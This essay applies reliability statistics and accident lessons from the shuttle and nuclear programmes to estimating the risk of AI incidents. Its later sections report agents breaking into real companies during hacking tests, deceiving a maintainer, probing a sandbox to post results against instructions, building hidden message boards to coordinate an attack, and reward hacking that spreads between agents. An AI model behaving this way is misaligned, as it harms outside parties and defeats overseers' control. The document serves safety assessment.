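The effect of one incident depends heavily on the prior. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025), a paper on inductive reasoning, works through the case of one failure under a flat prior. If one run in 10,000 fails, the predicted chance that the next will succeed is 99.98 per cent, compared with 99.99 per cent if none had failed. But that one failure refutes the hypothesis that runs never fail, so an assessor whose confidence came from that hypothesis loses all of it.

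In conservative Bayesian inference, the loss can be permanent. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) considered an assessor who divides the possible failure rates into intervals, gives each interval a probability, and wants to know the chance that the next m demands on the software will all succeed.

If there are only two intervals, a single failure reduces the guaranteed chance to zero, and no later run of successes can raise it. The least favourable prior puts all of the lower interval's probability at a failure rate of exactly zero, which the failure rules out, and the rest at a rate close to 1, where the software nearly always fails. A long run of successes would be very unlikely at that rate, but no other rate has any probability left.

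A third interval makes recovery after a failure possible, but only up to a ceiling. If the middle interval ends at a failure rate of y, the guaranteed chance of m successes can never exceed (1 − y)ᵐ. Suppose the assessor wants 95 per cent confidence that the next 1,000 runs will all succeed, and the middle interval ends at 1 in 10,000. The ceiling is then 90.5 per cent, so no number of clean runs would be enough. To make 95 per cent possible, the interval would have to end below about 5 in 100,000.

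Even when recovery is possible, a more cautious prior requires much more evidence. In one comparison, the software must have a 99 per cent chance of handling 46 further demands. With a flat prior, showing this takes 4,602 demands if the software handles them all and 9,229 if it fails once. With a partial prior that gives three intervals the same probabilities as the flat prior, but doesn't specify how the probability is spread within them, the totals are 46,861 and 52,320.

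An assessor can end up with no confidence in software that has failed only once in a million demands. Salako and Muhammad attribute this seemingly absurd result to how little the assessor was able to say beforehand. Someone with evidence that the failure rate is very low, but not zero, can state this as a separate belief, and a single failure then reduces confidence much less. An AI developer that expects occasional incidents should therefore say so before the first one, because adding the belief afterwards looks like an excuse.

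More incidents do not always remove the disagreement between priors. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles driverless cars would need to drive to support, with 95 per cent confidence, a claim that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. For one such claim, after a single death, the Jeffreys prior required 948 million miles, the flat prior 1.15 billion and the conservative method 3.88 billion. For a weaker claim, after 43 deaths, the two priors nearly agreed, at 6.33 and 6.40 billion, but the conservative method required 78.9 billion, so the choice of prior can still matter even when two standard priors agree.

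The kind of failure matters too. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. After one failure, an assessor who didn't record its type could regain confidence with a moderate amount of further operation. An assessor who knew the type could need a thousand times as much, or could never regain confidence if they had thought good software might almost never fail that way. So an assessor who knows that there were three AI incidents, but not what kind, may draw too favourable a conclusion even from a method designed to be conservative.

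### What can inform a prior about an AI model

The most obvious evidence is the record of similar systems. Anthropic argues from experience with earlier models in its August risk report. The rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much confidence such a record justifies, and Littlewood and Strigini applied it to software development methods. If a method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, the chance that it succeeds in the next is (n + 1) / (n + 2). By the same rule, if ten earlier models had no severe hidden misalignment, the eleventh would have a 92 per cent chance of having none. That is encouraging, but far short of the confidence people want about catastrophic behaviour.

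Even 92 per cent is probably too high. The rule assumes that the new model is another draw from the same population, although it may be more capable than its predecessors and may have been trained differently. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody had a convincing measure of similarity between software products, and there is none for language models either. The rule also assumes that all ten earlier models were free of hidden misalignment, which is hard to establish.

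Engineering evidence can justify a higher θ for some parts of a system than for others. Zhao and colleagues note that nobody can yet prove that the machine-learning core of a driverless car is correct, but engineers can verify a simple backup that brings the car to a safe stop. They suggest starting with the fraction of similarly verified systems that later proved free of safety faults, then lowering it to allow for doubts about the data. In an AI test, it is much easier to check that a machine has no route to the internet than to check what the model would do if it found one. The July incidents show the danger of assigning a high θ without that check, since Anthropic wrongly believed its test environments were isolated.

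Past results can also show that a prior is too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper cites an evaluation of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six datasets, in which errors persisted. This is a good reason to doubt that a new detector will have an error rate of zero. Evaluators have also found minor overstepping by AI agents in several recent models, which is a good reason to doubt that a new model will never overstep. A zero rate is more plausible for deliberate sabotage, but a developer still needs positive evidence that the rate is zero, such as results from tests that give the model an opportunity and a reason to sabotage something.

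Evidence used to set the prior must not also be included in the record. If a developer chooses a θ of 0.5 because 30,000 runs were clean, and then enters the same 30,000 runs into the formula, it counts them twice.

### Whether such priors are arbitrary

Two competent people can look at the same evidence about a model and choose a θ of 0.2 and 0.7, and no experiment will show which of them was right. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) describe practitioners they respect who reject probabilities for design faults as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines a method for attaching probabilities to the steps of a safety argument, and finds that in a large argument the overall confidence can quickly fall towards zero unless someone adjusts it by hand. For example, an argument with 20 independent steps, each 95 per cent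 certain, would have an overall confidence of 36 per cent. Adjusting the figure by hand, however, also lets people choose one that suits them.

A developer that releases a model after a clean test has judged the test sufficient, and that judgement depends on what the developer already believed about the model, whether or not it states that belief as a number. Stating the belief as a probability lets other people challenge it. Strigini (2025) gives the example of an aircraft maker's sales claim of a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight. In the 1980s, Littlewood had asked exactly how the company had turned this figure, a requirement, into a fact. A formal argument can show that such a claim is outlandish and what evidence would support a more modest one.

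People who favour stating priors explicitly disagree about how cautious to be. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* holds that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because cautious figures can backfire in later calculations. For instance, after a test with no incidents, the 95 per cent upper limit on the incident rate under a flat prior is three times the expected rate. A developer that used the limit for one model and the expected rate for another could choose the more dangerous of the two. A best estimate is therefore more useful for comparing options. The conservative method suits decisions about whether to allow something dangerous at all, which depend on how much confidence the evidence would force on a reasonable sceptic.

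Salako and Muhammad (2026) accept that no objectively correct prior exists. They recommend formal interviews with experts to make the judgement transparent, followed by a *sensitivity analysis*, which repeats the calculation for every reasonably defensible value. If the conclusion stays the same, the exact value does not matter.

The table does this for deliberate escape attempts in the July review. It assumes that the runs were independent and that the review would have caught any attempt. Each figure is the conservative formula's lower bound on confidence in the claim.

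| Claim about the rate of escape attempts | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 10,000 runs | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| At most 1 in 100,000 runs | 31% | 80% | 97% |
| At most 1 in a million runs | 11% | 54% | 91% |

On those assumptions, all three assessors can accept the first claim without settling their differences about θ. They disagree widely about the second. The 141,006 clean runs barely change their beliefs about the third, which move from 10 to 11 per cent, from 50 to 54 and from 90 to 91.

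## Does a benign incident lower or raise the estimated risk of a malign one?

Three benign incidents and no malign ones are compatible with a malign share of incidents, q, of up to 63 per cent. Each further benign incident lowers that limit but raises the estimate of how often incidents happen, and the risk of a malign incident depends on both.

### What benign incidents show about the malign share

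The calculation used for clean runs also works for incidents. If k independent incidents are all benign, the 95% upper bound on q is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Incidents, all benign (k) | 95% upper bound on the malign share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 44 | 6.6% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

Collecting 59 incidents would take about 2.8 million runs at the rate in Anthropic's July review. The bound assumes that investigators label every incident correctly and are as likely to notice a malign incident as a benign one.

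If all three July incidents were benign, the review contains no malign incident in 141,006 runs, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.1 malign incidents per 100,000 runs. Multiplying the upper bound on the overall incident rate, 5.5 per 100,000, by the upper bound on the malign share, 63 per cent, gives 3.5 per 100,000, which is too pessimistic. The rule-of-three bound would be the same with no benign incidents or with three hundred, so under the classical method benign incidents do not affect the estimated risk of malign ones. A Bayesian assessor may conclude that they do, depending on what the assessor believed about the rate and the share beforehand.

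### Joining the rate and the share

The Beta curves used earlier for an unknown rate also work for an unknown share. If the assessor's prior for q is a Beta curve with settings α and β, the expected malign share after k benign incidents is α / (α + β + k).

For the incident rate λ, counted per run, the convenient choice is a *Gamma* curve. Its height at λ is proportional to

λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

and its average is a / b. The assessor reasons as if they had already seen *a* incidents in *b* runs. The Poisson probability of k incidents in n further runs is proportional to λᵏ × e^(−nλ). Multiplying the two gives

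λ^(a+k−1) × e^(−(b+n)λ)

This is another Gamma curve, with a + k in place of a and b + n in place of b, so the expected incident rate is now (a + k) / (b + n).

Suppose the assessor's beliefs about the rate and the share are independent, meaning that learning one would not change their view of the other. They remain independent after the record, because the number of incidents bears only on the rate and the labels bear only on the share. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so the expected rate of malign incidents is

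[α / (b + n)] × [(a + k) / (α + β + k)]

The number of benign incidents, k, appears only in the second fraction, where each new incident adds one to both the top and the bottom. If a is less than α + β, the fraction starts below 1 and rises towards it, so a benign incident raises the estimated malign rate. If a is greater than α + β, the fraction starts above 1 and falls towards it, so a benign incident lowers the estimate. If the two are equal, the fraction stays at 1 and benign incidents don't change the estimate.

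The table compares three assessors who all expected one incident per 10,000 runs and one in ten incidents to be malign. They differ only in how much evidence they thought they had for each belief. The figures show how many malign incidents each assessor expects per million runs, after 141,006 runs.

| Assessor's prior | No incidents | 1 benign | 3 benign | 10 benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surer of the share (a = 1, b = 10,000, α = 1, β = 9) | 0.66 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
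| Equally sure of both (a = 1, b = 10,000, α = 0.1, β = 0.9) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Surer of the rate (a = 10, b = 100,000, α = 0.1, β = 0.9) | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.75 |

The assessor in the top row thinks they know what incidents are like but not how common they are. Three benign incidents quadruple their estimate of the incident rate, compared with seeing none, but lower their estimate of the malign share only from 1 in 10 to 1 in 13. Their estimate of the malign rate therefore roughly triples. They would need about 124,000 more runs without an incident to cancel the effect of just the first benign one.

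In the bottom row, the assessor thinks they know how common incidents are but has little idea what share of them are malign. Three benign incidents raise the estimated incident rate by only 30 per cent and cut the estimated malign share from 1 in 10 to 1 in 40.

The assessor in the middle row has the same amount of evidence on both questions. This is mathematically equivalent to believing that benign and malign incidents arise independently, each at its own unknown rate, so that you learn nothing about one kind by counting the other. An assessor is in this position if both beliefs come from the same set of earlier incidents and someone classified all of them.

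Evidence about the rate of incidents is often stronger or weaker than evidence about the share that are malign. Someone who has read many published accounts of AI incidents, without knowing how many runs produced them, has more evidence about the share than the rate, so a new benign incident should raise their estimate of the risk of a malign one. A developer that has counted thousands of automated alerts but investigated only a few has more evidence about the rate, so it can reasonably find a benign result reassuring.

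Flat priors are not neutral here either, because under them three benign incidents raise the estimated malign rate by 60 per cent. A flat prior on the rate has a = 1, and a flat prior on the share has α = β = 1, so a is less than α + β.

The rise is steepest for a developer that expected no incidents at all. Anthropic was in roughly this position before July, because it believed its tests had no route to the internet. Suppose such a developer's prior carries the weight of a tenth of an incident for the incident rate and one incident for the malign share. The first benign incident multiplies the expected incident rate by 11 and halves the expected malign share, so the estimated malign rate becomes 5.5 times as high. Later benign incidents matter less, because the estimate can never exceed ten times its starting value.

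A malign incident has a larger effect because it adds one to α as well. For the assessor in the middle row, one malign incident would raise the estimate from 0.66 to 7.3 per million. Mislabeling one incident can therefore change the estimate more than several extra benign incidents would.

### Eroded seals and near failures

Safety engineers disagree about how to interpret harmless failures. Some see them as proof that a system tolerates faults. Others see them as *precursors*, events that could have led to an accident if something else had also gone wrong.

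The space shuttle Challenger broke up soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters, and hot gas had escaped. On earlier flights, gas had eroded or leaked past some O-rings, but every shuttle had returned safely.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman criticised NASA officials for treating those flights as evidence of safety. On one earlier flight, an O-ring had eroded to a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a cutting experiment, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor, because the design did not allow for any cracks.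 The O-rings were not meant to erode either, and nobody understood why the erosion varied so much from flight to flight.

The bound on q applies to this argument too. If ten eroded seals have held, the chance that the next one fails could still be as high as 26 per cent, even if the conditions stay the same. Colder weather or a stronger jet of gas could make it higher.

Feynman made a similar criticism of how NASA judged the shuttle's main engines, whose turbine blades had developed cracks. The American aviation regulator counted a crack as a failure, but NASA came to count only a complete fracture, which made the record look better although the blades were no stronger. "With this definition no engine has yet failed," Feynman wrote.

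He also explained why near failures matter statistically. Shuttle managers put the chance of losing a vehicle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The 24 successful flights before Challenger's last could rule out only a loss rate above about 12 per cent, so they could not settle the dispute on their own. But near failures were much more likely if the engineers were right, since a shuttle as safe as the managers claimed should have had almost no serious trouble.

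This argument applies to AI whenever one trait could cause both benign and malign incidents. The Gamma–Beta formula leaves out this possibility because it assumes that beliefs about the rate and the share are independent. Suppose a model is equally likely to be careful or reckless. A careful model causes one benign incident per 200,000 runs and no malign ones. A reckless model causes one benign incident per 20,000 runs and one malign incident per 500,000.

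If 141,006 runs produce no incidents, the probability that the model is reckless falls from 50 per cent to 0.1 per cent. With one benign incident it falls to 1.3 per cent, and with two to 12 per cent, but with three it rises to 57 per cent. Each benign incident multiplies the odds that the model is reckless by ten, because a reckless model causes ten times as many benign incidents as one that isn't. The estimated risk of a malign incident rises with those odds, even though none has occurred.

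Benign incidents are evidence of recklessness only if reckless models cause them more often than careful ones, and a faulty test environment might lead both into the same break-ins equally often. Anthropic's first explanation of the July incidents suggests something like this happened, since it put most of the blame on the set-up. AISI's case suggests that benign incidents can still be a sign of risk. Its agent deceived a software maintainer in order to solve the assigned challenge, so the single-minded pursuit of a task that looks benign in most incidents led to a malign one.

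### Foam strikes

NASA had another chance to learn this lesson in February 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, again killing seven people. The cause was wing damage from a piece of insulating foam that had come off the external fuel tank during launch.

The shuttle's tank was designed to shed no debris, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) noted that debris damaged Columbia on its first flight, in 1981, and that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have found it hard to clear the flight if they had known how much debris to expect. During the Challenger inquiry, the shuttle programme's manager even cited a contractor's concern about foam as an example of how well the programme managed risk.

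Foam kept falling from the tank on almost every flight, and NASA did not fully understand why, according to Spaceflight Now's list of the board's conclusions, *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*. In a passage reprinted in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*, the board said schedule pressure had led to substandard components being increasingly accepted because they "had not interfered with the success of previous flights".

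After Columbia's last launch, a contractor's engineers classed the foam strike as "out-of-family" and considered it more serious than earlier strikes (NASA, 2011). Their concern was justified, but the term shows how far the standard had moved. The design allowed no debris, yet engineers now judged each strike partly by comparing it with those that earlier flights had survived.

The same could happen at an AI developer. If its agents regularly work around minor restrictions without doing harm, staff may begin to treat this as normal and investigate only what looks worse than last month's cases. Comparing each case with the original restriction would avoid this.

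### Why near misses feel reassuring

People also draw comfort from near misses for reasons other than schedule pressure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version they read. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss, when luck had saved the mission, as after a success, and differently after a failure.

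In further experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course. A supplement to Dillon and Tinsley's paper shows that in one experiment, everyone saw the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often.

This response could have been sensible, because an assessor who is surer of the rate of incidents than of the share that are harmful should also become less worried after a harmless one. Dillon and Tinsley considered this kind of Bayesian updating as an explanation, but concluded that people felt safer and changed their choices without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

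Expertise does not seem to protect against the effect. Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes a later study of hurricanes in which members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters bought less insurance after a near miss, and some bought none. People who had escaped by chance were also less willing to evacuate.

How people describe a near miss can change whether it makes them more or less cautious. In *Close encounters*, Dillon distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people remember as disasters avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, which they remember as disasters that almost happened. People take fewer precautions when they have a resilient near miss in mind, but more when the account stresses the harm that nearly occurred.

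The run in which Anthropic's research model stopped its attack sounds like resilience if readers learn only that the model stopped, but like a narrow escape if they also learn how rarely it backed off in the replays.

### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

Nuclear engineers try to replace these impressions with a calculation. American reactors have had very few serious accidents, so their number alone is weak evidence about the current risk. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a programme that estimates how close each reported event came to damaging a reactor's core.

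The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two versions of the calculation. If an event challenges the plant, such as a loss of outside electricity, analysts calculate the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance that core damage would follow given the event and any equipment that failed with it. If safety equipment was out of order but no such event occurred, they calculate how much the outage raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor at 1 in a million, though the threshold is higher for some events. It counts as important at 1 in 10,000 and as significant at 1 in 1,000.

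In 2024, nuclear plant operators filed 165 event reports. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) says that NRC staff dismissed 141 of them at the first screening, examined the other 24, and identified nine as precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding.

Many precursors are uneventful. At the Susquehanna plant, an emergency diesel generator was out of order for 96 days. This counted as a precursor for both reactors because the plant would have had one fewer source of backup power if the grid had failed. At Watts Bar, an operator closed the wrong valve while the other half of the same emergency cooling system was down for maintenance, leaving the reactor without either half. This loss was more complete than the one at Susquehanna, but it did not count as a precursor because the operator reopened the valve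 four minutes later, too soon for the loss to add much risk.

Over the ten years to 2024, the NRC identified 74 precursors, the lowest ten-year total in the programme's history. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk, so the number of precursors is a poor guide to how much risk they represent.

If cᵢ is the conditional probability that event i would have ended in an accident, the expected number of accidents from k events is

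c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ

Suppose three harmless AI incidents had a 50 per cent, a 10 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm. The expected number of serious incidents is then 0.61, even though none occurred, and the first incident accounts for about four-fifths of that. Counting only the serious incidents that occurred gives zero and ignores these probabilities.

*The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* (Bier and Yi, 1995) uses simulations to compare several ways of estimating accident rates from precursor data, which the paper describes as helpful when accidents are scarce. *On the application of near accident data to risk analysis of major accidents* (Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri, 2014) combines near-accident data with Bayesian methods because major accidents are too rare for conventional statistics.

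AI developers cannot yet estimate how close an incident came to disaster as well as nuclear engineers can. The NRC has a detailed model of each plant, including which pumps and generators have to fail before the core overheats. Nobody has a comparable model of how an agent's mistake turns into a disaster. Replaying a run many times, as Anthropic did, is a partial substitute because it measures how often the same situation turns out differently.

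Precursor analysis also works better for incidents that were benign because they caused no harm than for those that were benign because the model meant none. A diesel generator failure can be one step in an accident, but a model's honest mistake is not usually one step in a plan to deceive. The same safeguards may still have to contain both kinds of behaviour. If a test environment lets a confused model reach the internet, a malign model could reach it too, so a benign incident can reveal a weakness that makes malign behaviour more dangerous without making it more likely.

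### When each reading is right

AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, a commentary for workplace safety specialists, treats "resilient" and "vulnerable" more as ways of seeing a near miss than as kinds of near miss. That is true of how people react, but engineers can often tell which description is more accurate by asking what prevented the harm.

A benign incident should lower the estimated risk of a malign one when a safeguard designed for that kind of fault stopped it, engineers understand how, and the safeguard will work the same way next time. Suppose an agent tries 59 times to run a forbidden command and a permission system blocks every attempt. If the attempts are independent and representative, the 95% upper bound on the system's failure rate is just under 5%. This is good evidence that the permission system works, but the agent's repeated attempts are still worrying and would matter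 a great deal if someone later gave it wider permissions.

A repair can also justify some reassurance. Feynman counted about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running the shuttle's main engines. Thirteen came in the first half and three in the second, after engineers had studied the faults and fixed many of them. He still thought it reasonable to expect at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, or about one per 500 missions for each engine.

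When an incident stayed harmless because of luck, an outsider's quick action or something nobody understands, it is better read as a precursor to a harmful one. Most of the reassuring details in the 2026 cases involve one of these causes. PyPI, not Anthropic, took down Mythos 5's malicious package, and a volunteer maintainer refused the code from AISI's agent. The research model stopped on its own, but the replays suggest this was partly luck.

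Some benign incidents should neither lower nor raise the estimated risk of a malign one. If an agent crashes because a server runs out of memory, for example, the crash may have no connection with sabotage or deception. Benign and malign incidents then arise independently, as in the middle row of the table.

The models' own behaviour contributed to the July break-ins. Anthropic has since dealt with the faulty test environments, so a repeat through the same fault is less likely, but this does not change how readily the models explain away signs that a target is real. Until separate evidence shows that this tendency is harmless or that training has removed it, the three incidents should make the estimated risk of serious misbehaviour higher than if the same 141,006 runs had produced none.

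## Which runs count as trials, and are they independent?

The calculations so far have treated the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review as the trials. Anthropic counted the hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. If it had used a different criterion, the same behaviour would have produced a different rate.

### One set of incidents, several rates

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about 2 in 100,000. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, which is fewer than 1 in 100 million. The first rate is more than 2,500 times the second, but nothing about the models differs between the two calculations.

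The wider search covered tests unrelated to hacking, the environments in which Anthropic trains its models, and the logs of subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work. One job can therefore appear as several transcripts. The first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, under 2 per cent of the total, for signs of internet access such as web addresses. If that scan worked, a break-in over the internet could hardly have happened in the rest, so they don't count as trials of it.

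| What is counted | Number | Out of | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in Anthropic's wider search | 4 | 481 million transcripts | 0.008 |
| The same incidents, flagged transcripts only | 4 | 9.2 million transcripts | 0.4 |
| Incidents in the July review | 3 | 141,006 runs | 21 |
| Affected runs in the July review | 6 | 141,006 runs | 43 |
| AISI runs with an unsanctioned action | 10 | 122 runs | 82,000 |
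| The same, Mythos 5 only | 9 | 43 runs | 209,000 |

The last two rows come from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of July 2026. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in those ten runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Dividing actions by runs would give another rate, about 16 per hundred runs.

Longer runs give an agent more opportunity to cause an incident. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of overstepping its limits in each hour of work, a 30-hour run has about a 3 per cent chance of an incident, compared with 0.1 per cent for a one-hour run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, the isolated computer environment meant to contain it, so that it could post its results on the public site GitHub. OpenAI had told it to post them only to Slack, a workplace chat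 service. Earlier models gave up on that step. A rate per run taken from short tasks would understate the risk in long ones, and a rate per hour might too if agents grow more reckless as they get stuck.

### How often the situation arises

The rates in the table differ so much because each one mixes two quantities. Sort all the runs into situations, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let f be the fraction of runs in which a situation arises and d the probability that the model misbehaves when it does. The overall incident rate is then

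p = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The disposition is d. The developer, the users and chance determine f. Adding 100 million runs in which a model summarises documents lowers f for every hacking situation, and so lowers p, but it doesn't change any d.

A model with a strong disposition can therefore still have a low rate. When Anthropic recreated a faulty hacking exercise as a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful roughly 80 per cent of the time. A model with a d of 80 per cent would produce the July rate if the situation arose once in about 37,600 runs, as would a model with a d of 0.1 per cent if it arose once in 47 runs. To tell these two models apart, someone has to count how many of the 141,006 runs presented the situation.

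AISI's set-up made such situations much more common. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It did not tell the agents to avoid using the internet against outsiders, because this had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. The figure of 9 in 43 is therefore much closer to a measure of disposition than Anthropic's 3 in 141,006, but it still averages over different situations. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope, while in others the agent had the instructions it needed and overstepped anyway.

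Which total to use depends on the question. A developer that wants to predict next year's incidents can divide by all its runs if it expects the same mix of tasks. To judge the model, it should divide by the runs in which the model had both an opportunity and some reason to misbehave. Anthropic's statement that these behaviours are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack, is mostly about f. It may well be right, but it isn't evidence that d is small.

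The number of trials that bear on one situation is n × f, which can be small even when the record is large. Suppose 10 million runs pass without an incident, and only ten of them involved both an impossible task and a way onto the internet. The 95% upper bound on the overall incident rate is 3 in 10 million, but the 95% upper bound on d in that situation is 26%.

Situations that look alike can differ greatly in risk. OpenAI's hacking test ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before July 2026. Agents taking the test later began to exchange messages without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed came from those 198. By that measure, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up in the messages. A tester who removed the unsolved tasks as useless for measuring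 skill would also have removed most of the evidence about this behaviour.

### What repeated runs are worth

The binomial and Poisson formulas assume independent runs, but runs of an AI model can depend on each other in several ways.

All copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and so the same dispositions. We can still estimate that model's own failure rate from many runs, just as we can learn how bent a coin is by tossing it many times. But even a million runs of one model provide little evidence about other models. Many copies can also fail at once, because unlike a thousand employees, a thousand copies of a model may all react to a misleading instruction in the same way.

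Runs also share tasks and set-ups. A developer often gives a model the same task many times, and if the task contains a hidden fault, every repetition contains it. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If n runs fall into clusters of m runs each, the *effective sample size* is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between two runs in the same cluster, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always have the same result. The formula comes from the variance of the total result. If each run's result has variance v, the total for n independent runs has variance nv. In clusters of m, each run also has a covariance of ρv with each of the m − 1 others, which adds n(m − 1)ρv. This multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, so the n runs count as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones.

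Suppose 141,000 runs cover 1,000 tasks, with 141 runs of each. The table gives the effective number of runs and the approximate 95% upper bound on the rate of a kind of incident that never occurred.

| Correlation within a task (ρ) | Effective number of runs | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 141,000 | 2.1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 58,750 | 5.1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 9,400 | 32 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 in 100,000 |

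With even a small correlation, most of the repetitions add little. When ρ is 1 (the last row), more runs of the same tasks would add nothing, whereas new tasks would help in every row. Nobody can estimate ρ for sabotage from a record that contains no sabotage. A developer can measure it for a more common kind of misbehaviour, but would then have to assume that sabotage clusters to a similar degree.

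### Four runs, or 700 agents

The four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company did not influence one another, since each agent worked alone, but they shared a test, a network fault and a target. They should count as one event when estimating how often Anthropic's test environments go wrong, but as four when estimating Opus 4.7's disposition in that test, along with every run of the same test in which it left the company alone. The choice makes a modest difference in the July review, where counting three incidents gives a 95% upper bound of 5.5 in 100,000 and counting six affected runs as if they were independent gives 8.4 in 100,000.

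Independence matters far more for the incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, agents taking ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Greenblatt (2026) estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used such a channel. According to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, which summarises the same investigation, 700 of them joined the attack.

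Treating those as 700 independent incidents would fix the rate to within about 7 per cent, while treating them as one would give a 95% interval whose upper end is about 220 times its lower end. For estimating how often such attacks start, one incident is closer to the truth, because the agents shared stolen credentials and methods of attack and influenced each other's decisions. One agent that was trying to run code on Hugging Face's systems paused, reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on.

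The 700 agents still matter because they show how large one event can become, and expected harm depends on the number of events multiplied by their size. They also provide evidence about how willing agents are to join in, since about 58 per cent of those that used the channel did, while others refused. But that percentage is much less certain than it looks, because 1,200 agents in one cluster provide about as much information as ten independent ones if the correlation between them is even 0.1.

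The message board was the second that agents had built. They built the first during training in May and June. OpenAI wiped it out in early July when it rebuilt the package store, though its security leaders didn't know the board existed. Agents had made the second by 8 July. Two message boards are a very small sample, but the second appeared after a repair, which suggests that the situation that allowed the first and the agents' disposition to build one both remained.

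### Cheating that spreads

We can't tell from the Hugging Face incident how much the agents' influence on each other mattered, because nobody ran the same agents without a message board. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this kind of influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

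Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions told the agent not to bypass the tests, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce that wrong answer.

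Among agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared file of the team's previous submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In the first round, when the file was empty and agents had no examples to follow, 33 per cent cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included that sentence, while team agents with an empty file and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

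Marking a cheat as rejected helped only partly. When an AI reviewer checked the submissions, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat both gives permission and shows how to cheat, and the rejected ones still showed how.

Seeing an example of cheating could also affect what an agent did on later problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem with an empty file, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty file. The difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

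In another experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 per cent of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12 per cent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest 2 per cent. That comparison is weaker evidence than the team experiments, because only the planted agent's neighbours were randomly assigned to see a cheat. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the task made a great difference even when the network included a cheater.

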